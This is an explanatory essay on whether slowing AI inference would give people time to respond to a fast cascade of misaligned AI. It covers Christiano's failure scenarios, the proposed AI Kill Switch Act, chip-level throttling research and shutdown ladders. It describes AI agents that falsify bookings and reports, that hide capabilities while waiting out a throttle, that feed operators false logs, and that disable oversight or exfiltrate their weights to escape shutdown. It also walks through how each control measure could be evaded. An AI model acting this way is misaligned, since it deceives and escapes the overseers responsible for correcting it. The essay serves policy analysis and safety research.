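# Whether Slowing AI Inference Would Blunt a Fast-Moving Cascade of Misaligned AI

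## What would be slowed, and what a cascade is

Slowing AI inference is a proposed emergency measure for when AI systems seem to have started doing damage and nobody yet knows how far it will go. The companies that operate the systems would run them slower, or run fewer of them, rather than shut them all down, while people work out whether the failure is real and what to do about it. People who think about AI risk disagree on whether this would help, mostly because they disagree on fairly concrete questions, such as how quickly people notice trouble and how much computing a harmful act takes.

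### Inference, tokens, agents and copies

A developer trains a large AI model in one long computation, which sets the model's internal numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can then run the model to produce output, which is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, so engineers usually measure inference speed in tokens per second.

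An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as a database search or a payment. The software carries it out and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next command. Much of an agent's ability comes from this loop. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that a model of modest ability on its own can become a powerful agent once it has tools and a lasting memory.

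An agent spends only part of its time generating tokens and the rest waiting for a web page to load, a program to finish or a person to reply. The inference share, *f*, is the fraction of a process's elapsed time spent generating tokens, and it limits how much any given slowdown of inference can delay the process.

A copy is one running instance of a model, working on its own stream of text. An operator with enough chips can run thousands of copies from a single set of weights. Because the copies share the same training, a fault in one is probably present in the others.

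### What a throttle can limit

A throttle is any measure that cuts inference without stopping it. A speed cap limits how many tokens a second each copy may produce. A copy cap limits how many copies may run at once. An operator can also limit total computation, which for a given model is roughly copies times speed, without specifying how the remaining capacity is divided. The numbers below are illustrative.

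| | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No throttle | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Speed cap | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Copy cap | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Cap on the total only | 500 (operator's choice) | 10 | 5,000 |

All three throttles cut the total by 90%, but one leaves many slow agents running and another leaves a few fast ones.

The stretch factor, *S*, is how many times longer a process takes once a throttle is on. If a speed cap makes token generation *k* times slower and everything else stays the same, then *S* = (1 − *f*) + *f* × *k*, where *f* is the share of the process's original time spent on inference. In another illustrative example, a tenfold slowdown makes a process that spends 90% of its time on inference take 9.1 times as long, and one that spends 20% take 2.8 times as long. If the harm was six hours away, it would now be about 55 hours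 away in the first case and 17 in the second.

Those hours matter because of the decision window, the time between the first usable alarm and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. Operators impose an emergency throttle only after an alarm, so it can lengthen what remains of that window but can't slow anything that happened earlier. A standing cap is always in force, so it also slows what happens before the alarm, but it gives users slower service every day.

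### What a misaligned cascade would look like

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and operators did not intend. A cascade is a failure in which each step makes further steps more likely or faster, so that the harm grows by itself. A misaligned cascade is one that involves misaligned AI systems.

In an invented example, a storm closes a large port, and several hundred freight firms rely on AI agents, all running the same model, to find trucks and warehouse space. Training rewarded the model for on-time deliveries and taught it that staff step in when they see a broken rule. A few agents book space under false priority codes and leave this out of their reports. As space runs short, agents elsewhere that had followed the rules can now meet their targets only by doing the same, and the agents that buy for hospitals and supermarkets begin to hoard. The fraud-detection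 software runs on the same model and lets the false bookings through. By evening, food and medicine are in the wrong places, and the people who could intervene are reading summaries that the agents wrote.

The damage happened because each false booking led other agents to make more. Nobody planned this, and no single agent did very much.

### Christiano's two failures

The idea goes back to *What failure looks like*, a 2019 post by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for that field. The post describes two ways things could go wrong, both different from the familiar image of one malicious machine that catches its makers off guard.

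One of the failures Christiano described is slow. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, but the measures drift away from what people wanted. A police force with such tools can lower reported crime by hiding crime. Companies, investors and legislators improve their metrics while human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is going. He thought there might never be a distinct moment when most people agreed that something had gone wrong, and he called this "going out with a whimper."

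The other, the "bang", builds up quietly and then happens fast. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps whatever scores well. A system that wants influence will score well, because doing well in training is a good way to get influence. Testing may not weed it out, because if developers favour systems that seem harmless, a system that isn't harmless does best by seeming so. Meanwhile automation spreads, until society could not recover if many automated systems failed together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. From that point, influence-seeking systems stand to gain more from the aftermath of a breakdown than from continuing to behave.

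Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few automated systems fail in response, which makes the disturbance larger and pushes more systems into conditions unlike anything in their training, so those fail as well. Frightened people make it worse. He thought this differed from an ordinary accident because the influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards, and people probably could not get rid of them.

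Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers, though he found it very plausible that they would appear by default. He also granted that any precise picture of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. One commenter objected that AI risk takes too many forms for a single story to cover most of the probability. Christiano didn't say how long the cascade would last. It could take an afternoon or a month, and the difference matters a good deal because slowing inference would only provide more time.

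An emergency throttle makes sense only against the fast failure. A cascade has a beginning and a sequence of steps, some of which depend on inference. The slow failure has no alarm to respond to, and running AI systems at a tenth of their speed for a week would barely affect a process that takes years. However, Christiano worried that if people become good at catching small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one, and the first unmistakable warning could be the cascade itself.

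### The AI Kill Switch Act

Until recently, lawmakers who wanted to limit AI computation focused on training. Ansari points out that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and that a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on training runs above 10²⁶. Neither places any obligation on inference.

The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the US Congress, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or a shutdown, according to Ted Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. They cited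 that month's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. However, the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, as Virtualization & Cloud Review noted in *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

The bill covers a system if its development used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, and if the company offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Coverage therefore still depends on the cost of development, although the bill's powers apply to systems in use.

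The posted draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is weaker on slowing than the sponsors' summary. Companies would have to be able to stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Throttling is instead part of a graduated framework that the Secretary of Homeland Security must consider requiring. That framework starts with throttling the inference rate, user access or the allocation of computing power, and also covers disabling a capability, suspension, shutdown, and a switch to a backup or an earlier version. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that companies would have to be able to reduce computing power, but under the draft that depends on the rules the secretary writes.

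The graduated framework would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk. An emergency order needs more. The secretary, working through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
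- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

Only the second of the four requires large-scale harm, so in principle an order could come early in a cascade. None of them counts if it happens in structured testing, which may exclude a case like Hugging Face, where the trouble began in a test.

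Any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident." It may include any of the four mandatory abilities, and the wording seems to allow something milder, such as a speed cap. Anadolu interprets this to mean that officials could first tell a company to limit access or reduce computing power, and move to suspension only later.

The company carries out the order, and the government gets no switch or direct access to the servers. The company must act "as soon as practicable", preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check compliance by audit or inspection. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The company can later challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million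 a day.

Putting the duty on developers makes practical sense because most of their customers could not do the job. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey by Kiteworks, a software company, in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time. Kiteworks has an interest in the subject, but it had forecast only 60%.

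The bill provides only for emergency measures. A limit on AI systems in ordinary times would need a different law.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of this is law. On 26 November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the new Congress begins in January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

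Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried on 16 September to fast-track a related bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, as A News reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy's bill would let companies decide whether to use the switch. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September. The milder Stop Rogue AI Act, from 15 September, would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for controlling agents.

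Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers outside audits and incident reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without her Republican partner. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause the training of advanced systems and the release of new ones. Both versions of that act were still in committee when The Standard published *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

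Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, but the president has resisted limits on the AI industry. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) listed a kill switch among the ideas under discussion and reported no clear consensus on which would reach a final bill.

### The two positions

Supporters of slowing AI inference argue that a cascade of AI failures could move too fast for the people responsible for stopping it, and that a slowdown would give those people hours or days to find out what is happening and choose a response. They expect people to be willing to order a slowdown early, while there is still little evidence, because it is far less disruptive than a shutdown and easy to reverse.

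Skeptics reply that a slowed system is still running, and that the most harmful steps may need so little computation, or depend so little on inference, that a throttle barely delays them. Extra time also does not help if nobody has noticed the problem or nobody is ready to act. Skeptics also think that evidence strong enough to justify slowing a system usually justifies stopping it.

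## The case for slowing: it gives people time to decide

Supporters of a throttle argue that an AI agent can write and act many times faster than a person can read, so a failure that spreads from agent to agent may be over before the people responsible can arrange a call. Because those people can't work much faster, supporters propose narrowing the gap by slowing the agents.

### How far apart the speeds are

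OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, produces 71 tokens a second in its Max setting, according to *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*, a Korean-language page from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Another of the firm's pages gives 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 runs at 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

Customers can also pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a setting that runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster, at a higher price and with no change in ability. Some other companies' models are much faster still. Inception's Mercury 2 was the fastest of the 87 models ranked in MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), at 1,075 tokens a second in June 2026.

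An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute and types perhaps 40. The comparison below assumes that a token is about three-quarters of a word.

| | Tokens per second | Words in one hour | Hours for one person to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 0.9 | 2,400 | 0.2 |
| Person reading | 5 | 14,400 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 143,000 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 71 | 192,000 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 130 | 356,000 | 25 |
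| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 2,900,000 | 200 |

The table covers one copy of each model. While a company's managers meet for an hour to discuss an alarm, one copy of Astra can write about two novels' worth of text, and the company may be running thousands of copies.

Official timetables are even slower. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a 2025 proposal, would have companies notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours of discovering an incident at the latest. In 24 hours, one copy of Astra could write 4.6 million words. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a tentative plan posted on a forum, sets aside the first six hours for preserving evidence, before anyone tries to interpret it. That seems sensible, but a cascade that takes ten hours would be more than half over by then.

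Word counts overstate the problem somewhat, because much of what an agent writes is reasoning or code that has no direct effect on the outside world, and a supervisor doesn't need to read all of it. But anyone who wants to know why an agent did something has to read at least some of what it wrote and probably check it against what other agents were doing.

In *Control Inversion*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, illustrates this with a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly growing company. During an hour-long meeting, 50 hours would pass at the company, more than a working week. The executive could be wise and well-informed and still find that most decisions had already been made.

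Supporters also expect the speed gap to last. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, notes that current systems already produce prose and code orders of magnitude faster than people do, and says there is no reason for that advantage to vanish once AI matches the best human thinkers. The table supports this for writing, with Astra about 80 times as fast as the typist, but Astra is only about 13 times as fast as the reader. Slowing Astra tenfold would bring each copy down to 7 tokens a second, or about 320 words a minute, which a quick reader could more or less follow. Nobody could follow a thousand such copies, though, which is one reason some people would rather cut the number of copies.

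### More time or a weaker system

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), computer engineers at Princeton University, make the argument most precisely in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They reason that the danger from an AI system depends on the quality and speed of its output, both of which depend on hardware. Cutting the available hardware means that the system either takes much longer to produce work of the same quality, which slows the threat and gives people time to investigate, or keeps up its pace by switching to a weaker model, which reduces the threat.

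Slowing inference has the advantage that nobody needs to know what the system is trying to do. Ma and colleagues think a full shutdown suits a threat that is certain and severe. People usually can't see a model's intentions clearly enough to classify it as safe or unsafe, so Ma and colleagues want a response that can be strengthened gradually as suspicion grows.

Ma and colleagues would build the throttle into the chips that run AI models. Software controls run on the same machines as the agents, and an agent with broad access might find a way to change them. Ma and colleagues assume that neither an AI model nor a human intruder could alter the chip's circuits.

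They tested the idea in a simulation of Nvidia's A100, a chip for data centres. A language model works in two phases. It processes the text it has been given, mostly in parallel, and then writes its answer one token at a time. The team squeezed ten different features of the chip, mostly parts of its memory system, down to an eighth of their normal level, and measured how much longer each phase took. They then chose four as practical throttles:

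| What the throttle does, at its deepest setting | Loss of performance when reading | Loss of performance when writing |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks the chip's main cache, a store of fast memory | 80% | 3% |
| Delays each request to that cache | 3% | 80% |
| Limits how often the cache can reply | 66% | 19% |
| Limits access to the memory that each processor core shares | 63% | 17% |

An 80% loss of performance means the work takes five times as long. None of the four throttles achieved this in both phases, so an operator who wanted to slow everything an agent does would probably need to combine two. When the team tried pairs, most had overlapping effects and slowed the work less than the separate effects would suggest.

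The throttles did well on other measures. All but one of six ordinary programs for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing slowed far less than the language models did, whereas switching off processor cores slowed nearly everything. The chip also settled at its new speed almost immediately. Ma and colleagues put the slowest case at about 50 milliseconds, although the 80,000 clock cycles they report would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at the chip speed they give. Either delay matters little when the aim is to gain hours.

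These results come from a simulator. Manufacturers would have to build the throttles into future chips, and the chips already in data centres would not have them. Ma and colleagues expect similar results on newer designs, which rely even more on memory, but they haven't shown this. For now, an operator would have to slow inference through software, much as Anthropic already speeds it up with the fast mode it sells as a setting.

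The team treats detection as a separate research problem, but suggests that either a classifier on the chip or a cryptographically signed order from a trusted authority could trigger the slowdown. The classifier would need advances in understanding what happens inside models. Either way, the extra time would start only once a person or an automated system had recognised the danger.

If an agent keeps its pace by switching to a weaker model, people get no more time to decide. Ma and colleagues still count this as a success, because they want to force a loss of ability. I expect that to hold for harms that only the strongest models can carry out, but the switch does little to prevent harms that the weaker model can carry out just as well.

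### How much time a slowdown gains

The size of the delay depends on the inference share *f* and on *k*, the number of times slower that token generation becomes. With the terms collected, the formula for the stretch factor is

*S* = 1 + *f*(*k* − 1).

Slowing a process that originally takes *T* hours gains *f*(*k* − 1)*T* hours, which is *k* − 1 times the hours it spent generating tokens. The table uses an illustrative process that takes ten hours at full speed. A fivefold slowdown matches the best result in the Princeton simulation. The last column gives the slowdown that would make the process last 72 hours.

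| Inference share (*f*) | Hours if 5 times slower | Hours if 10 times slower | Slowdown needed for 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 46 | 91 | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 30 | 55 | 13 times |
| 0.1 | 14 | 19 | 63 times |

With an inference share of 0.9, a tenfold slowdown extends a crisis that would end the same night to nearly four days. With a share of 0.1, it adds nine hours, which people might spend asleep.

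The share of an agent's time spent on inference varies a lot between tasks. According to claudefa.st, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's software, fast mode speeds up token generation but not the tools an agent runs. Likewise, a throttle would slow only token generation. Suppose an agent on Claude Opus 5 writes 3,000 tokens of code in 57 seconds and then runs a test that takes five minutes. Inference takes up only 16% of that time, so slowing it tenfold would make the whole step take 2.4 times as long.

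The formula is only as good as its assumptions, and several of them favour the throttle:

- **The steps follow one another.** If agents work in parallel, only the longest chain of dependent steps sets the finishing time, and *f* has to describe that chain.
- **The agent uses as many tokens as before.** An agent that reasons less at each step, or hands work to ordinary software, recovers some of the lost time.
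- **The throttle reaches every model involved.** Work that moves to another company's model continues at full speed.
- **Nobody starts more copies.** For work that divides easily, ten times as many copies could cancel a tenfold speed cap.
- **The slowdown starts at the beginning.** If the alarm comes six hours into the ten-hour process with a share of 0.9, only the last four hours stretch, to about 36.

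The effect of a proportional slowdown also depends on how fast the agent was already running. In fast mode, the process with nine hours of token generation would take 4.6 hours instead of ten. An order to run at a tenth of current speed would lengthen that to 37 hours, but a fixed cap on tokens per second would produce the same 91 hours in either mode. A regulator who wanted a predictable delay would therefore do better to set a maximum speed than to require a proportional cut.

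### Three proposals for limits

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes a standing cap on inference speed that would be in place before anything goes wrong. AI chips could include security features like those that let a phone maker lock a stolen phone remotely. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, could use these features to enforce the cap. It could also license computation in small amounts, so that a model would stop if the next licence didn't arrive.

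Aguirre suggests capping the computation any AI system can use to produce its output at 10²⁰ FLOP per second (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). He equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the cap would allow one system about 100,000 of them. He admits that computation is a very imperfect proxy for ability and risk, but prefers it because officials can measure and verify it and because only a handful of companies make the chips.

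Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the cap to include every computation that could have changed the output, including those by other AI models, back to the point where a person made a significant change to the input. Agents that use each other's output would therefore seem to count together, so a developer couldn't escape the cap by splitting one system into many small ones.

The cap is meant to prevent runaway superintelligence. It would almost certainly not affect a few hundred freight-booking agents, which need far fewer than 100,000 chips. A less prominent part of the plan seems more useful in a cascade. Clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, a hundredth of the cap, would need regular permission from the remote governor to keep computing. Whoever grants that permission could restrict it during an emergency.

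Aguirre expects any such limit to weaken over time. He cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for the most capable AI systems, after five years 10²⁰ FLOP per second would do the work of almost 10²² today, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes limits that switch on only when something goes wrong. He separates accidental loss of control, in which AI systems interact too quickly or become too tightly linked for people to keep up, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system deliberately works against people. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, meant "to slow down or decouple, investigate, and restore." His examples include rate limiters on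 autonomous decisions, kill switches, and points where a person must approve the next step.

One of his accidental scenarios is a cascade event, a fast feedback loop among loosely connected AI systems that outpaces human oversight although no system intends it. The false-booking example is similar. Extra time looks most valuable in this situation because the loop may die out once the systems react to each other more slowly.

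Gruetzemacher doesn't list rate limiters for adversarial cases. Because an adversary adapts, he wants measures that escalate and stay in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. Christiano's cascade contains both adversarial and non-adversarial failures, since ordinary systems break down and influence-seeking ones take advantage. Gruetzemacher accepts that cases can overlap, but his framework gives much less support to slowing once a system is resisting.

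The oldest of the three proposals is closest to what companies can do now. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways for developers to restrict a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. These include limits on frequency, such as a maximum number of outputs an hour, and caps on the number of prompts, calls to outside software, users, and applications that rely on the model.

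They illustrate this with a hypothetical company that raises its limit on prompts per hour. Agents had been running out of prompts a few minutes into every hour, so the higher limit makes them useful for the first time. Journalists later discover that people are using the agents to destabilise a small country's government, and that a network of agents is stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, then lifts it several months later, after identifying those responsible.

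The story suggests that a frequency limit might work well against agents in particular, because a person chatting with a model may never notice a cap that stops an agent within minutes. But such a limit works only if the company controls access to the model, and O'Brien and colleagues say these restrictions are largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download.

### Why people might slow a system before they would stop it

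Supporters also argue that a slowdown is easier to order than a shutdown. A shutdown does large and immediate damage, and whoever orders one on a false alarm will have to answer for it. O'Brien and colleagues note that shutting down a model can break customers' applications, drive those customers to competitors, and in some industries lead to deaths. They offer a range of milder measures partly so that companies will find it easier to act as a precaution.

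Suppose that a measure costs *C*, that it would prevent harm worth *H* if the cascade is real, and that the probability of a real cascade is *p*. The measure is worth taking once *p* × *H* exceeds *C*, so *p* has to exceed *C*/*H*. In an illustrative case, a shutdown costs $100 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm, so it is worth taking above a probability of 10%. A speed cap costs $10 million and would prevent half the harm, so it is worth taking above 2%. If evidence builds up hour by hour, the operator can justify the speed cap well before the shutdown.

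The speed cap loses this advantage if it prevents too little harm. If it prevented only a tenth of the harm in the same example, its threshold would also be 10%, and there would be no reason to use it first. The argument therefore depends on a large stretch factor and on people using the extra time well.

A speed cap is also easier to order because it can be undone. An operator can lift it as soon as an alarm turns out to be false, and most customers will have had slow service rather than none. Hospitals and emergency services could keep full speed throughout, as in the example from O'Brien and colleagues, although in a cascade like the freight one, those exemptions might cover some of the agents causing the trouble.

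None of these authors offers evidence that companies or officials would act sooner. Their argument from incentives seems plausible, but competition could discourage even a mild slowdown when customers can switch to a faster rival within minutes. To get around this, O'Brien and colleagues suggest having some restrictions trigger automatically when a failure could spread quickly. The system would already be slowed, and people would then decide whether to speed it up again.

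## The case against: a slowed system is still running

A slowed AI system keeps the goals, skills and access it had at full speed. A misaligned system that makes plans might also adapt to a throttle, which an accident like the freight failure would not do. Many critics would therefore rather stop such a system than slow it, and some doubt that governments should order either.

### A capable system can spend its tokens well

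Cutting an agent's tokens by 90% cuts the harm by 90% only if every token does equal harm. A capable agent could drop its routine work and keep the few actions that matter most. If, for example, a tenth of its possible actions account for 60% of the damage it could do, and it can tell which ones they are, a 90% cut prevents only 40% of the damage.

A restriction may not make the agent give up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a new model could pursue an objective over a long period through repeated attempts. When earlier models reached the limits of their test environment, they stopped and returned to the user, but the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways out. This is only loosely comparable to throttling, which blocks nothing outright.

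Supporters can reply that an agent has to use tokens exploring before it knows which actions do the most damage, and a throttle slows that exploration. This reply is weakest for the most capable agents, which need the least exploration.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) simulates an agent that spends some of its time on unproductive search and some on tests and permissions that take just as long however intelligent it is. More intelligence shortens only the search. Compulsory authorisation steps therefore held back the most intelligent agents disproportionately, because they had little wasted time to absorb the delay.

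The illustrative figures below apply the same reasoning to a throttle. Both agents wait ten hours for outside events, and they search only by generating tokens.

| | Ordinary agent | Highly capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent searching | 90 hours | 1 hour |
| Total time at full speed | 100 hours | 11 hours |
| Total with tokens ten times slower | 910 hours | 20 hours |
| Total with 20 extra hours of authorisation | 120 hours | 31 hours |

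In the simulation, the throttle makes the ordinary agent take nine times as long and the capable agent less than twice as long. The authorisation delay adds a fifth to the ordinary agent's time and nearly triples the capable agent's. If real agents behave like this, a waiting period at a bank or cloud provider would do more than a speed cap to slow capable agents, the ones people most want to slow. But the result follows largely from how the simulation divides up an agent's time, so it gives a reason to expect this pattern but doesn't measure how real agents behave.

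### Work can move to other computers

Slowing inference affects only the computers whose operators apply the limit. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says that the software around a model, known as the harness, can switch from one model to another. If OpenAI cut him off, he could switch to Anthropic, then to a private cloud model from Amazon, Google or xAI, and finally to a Chinese model. He says a harness is 20 to 30 lines of code that can be hosted anywhere on the internet, and concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work.

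That conclusion seems too strong for the short term. A harness can do nothing until a model responds, so if the main providers all slowed a suspect customer at once, the agent would have to use another model, which might be weaker. But this requires competitors to alert one another within minutes, and it doesn't work against an agent whose harness runs a downloaded model on its own hardware.

A system might also copy its own weights to another site. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, point out that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run an escaped system are more numerous, smaller and harder to spot than those that could have produced it. Sending a file takes very few tokens. If the system already has access to its weights and a way to send them out, slowing its text generation tenfold might hardly delay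 the transfer.

Most of this counts against a full stop as well. Colgan and colleagues, who study the question as political scientists, set out a ladder of six responses to an AI system that has escaped control, and give a way that each could fail:

| Response | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| Disconnecting it and revoking its credentials | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
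| Shutting down the model | Copies run on computers that the developer doesn't control |
| Shutting down the facility | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Ordering network companies to cut it off | One missed connection is enough |
| Cutting the electricity | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

Some researchers conclude that US officials could not cut power to data centres both quickly and lawfully. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

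A stop does have one advantage here, because it ends the copies within reach at once, while a throttle leaves them running and able to arrange their own escape. An operator who slows a system and suspects it might try to escape should therefore also cut its network access and revoke its credentials, since neither measure depends on how fast the system writes.

### A patient system can wait

A system with long-term goals could respond to a throttle by behaving well until the operator lifts it. Such a system would lose little by waiting, while slow service would inconvenience customers every day. The influence-seeking systems Christiano describes would already have been behaving well before the throttle, and could do so for a few more weeks.

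Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which speed matters very little. A company adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking. Over several weeks, its agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, and begins to extract payments that it calls consulting fees. It gives the company false logs throughout. A throttle might turn weeks into months, but nobody would have a reason to use the extra time while the logs looked normal.

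Some systems have only a limited time to act. The freight agents have to book space before others take it, and an influence-seeker that was counting on the confusion after a storm loses its chance if the port reopens first. If a cascade depends on a disturbance, the conditions that made it possible may be gone by the time slowed systems act.

Investigators can also use the quiet period to compare the agent's reports with outside records from before the alarm, such as bank statements or the freight companies' own bookings. The agent's conduct after the slowdown is much weaker evidence, since a system that is waiting would look the same as one that was never dangerous. An operator therefore learns very little from a week of good behaviour about whether it is safe to lift the throttle.

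### The slowdown may act as a warning

A system that expects people to shut it down has a reason to act early, and it could take a sudden drop in speed as a sign that somebody is suspicious. In a statement that Ted Lieu's office published in support of the AI Kill Switch Act, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. Those tests concerned shutdowns, and a model may not treat a slowdown the same way.

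The system would first have to notice the slowdown. A model cannot directly sense its own speed, but an agent can compare the times on successive messages or files. The chip-based throttle that Ma and colleagues propose would have no interface visible to software, which should prevent an agent from switching it off but not from timing its own work. An agent might also read about the order, because the draft AI Kill Switch Act would have the company notify operators and users as far as practicable, and many agents can read their users' email.

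Online services already speed up and slow down with demand, and operators could make any one slowdown less informative by adding others at random. A constant speed cap gives no signal because it never changes.

Acting early is also risky for the system. It would have to carry out its plan slowly and before it was ready, and a failed attempt would confirm a doubtful alarm. This helps the people in charge only if the attempt fails. If the system needs only a few more steps to do irreversible damage, provoking it is a serious mistake, and stopping it quickly is much safer.

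A slow stop has the same problem. If a company shuts down its data centres one after another over several hours, the copies still running get a much clearer warning than they would from a throttle.

### A half measure may replace a stop

Managers under pressure may choose a throttle because it lets them act without upsetting many customers, then leave it in place while the evidence gets worse. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, managers don't have to justify keeping the system running.

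OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in by stopping some of its work completely rather than slowing all of it. Safety experts thought the models involved might have crossed into a risk category for which OpenAI's own policies required a temporary pause in development, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). In August the company said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, was holding back its largest planned training run, and had suspended a significant number of other projects until they met a stricter security standard, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Whether these measures fell short of the policy depends on how dangerous the models were, which the experts left uncertain.

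Stopping a small part of a system can also be better than slowing all of it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji et al., 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, advises policymakers to ask which intervention would halt the incident with the least disruption. Throttling passes that test only if slowing the system is enough to break the feedback loop. If investigators can trace the incident to one customer's agents, blocking that customer would halt it while everyone else continued at full speed.

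When investigators can't identify the source, the simplest safeguard is a deadline. The throttle would become a full stop after a fixed number of hours unless someone showed that the alarm was false. Managers would then have to justify keeping the system running instead of justifying a stop. A deadline also limits what a system can gain by waiting, though a system that knows the rule would have more reason to act early.

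### The case for an off switch

The best-known advocates of a full stop work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that considers human extinction the likely result of building smarter-than-human AI with current methods. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI asks governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down unsafe AI systems and projects. MIRI says a disaster that governments recognised as a warning could lead to a short pause and then a long international halt in developing the most advanced AI, but such a warning may never come, so governments might have to use the switch without one.

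Such a halt has a different aim from a throttle. MIRI mainly wants to prevent companies from building more capable systems, and slowing existing systems for a few days would not prevent that.

Emergencies get separate treatment in a paper by three MIRI researchers, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They outline a plan for a world in which leaders act only after serious harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency itself, then set up worldwide monitoring of AI computing. For the emergency, the three researchers suggest:

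- finding the hardware on which a rogue system is running, for instance through its internet address;
- making it harder for the system to spread, with identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job sites;
- shutting it down, which they consider fairly easy if it is still inside data centres;
- fitting circuit breakers to stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that AI systems can't cause cascading failures in them.

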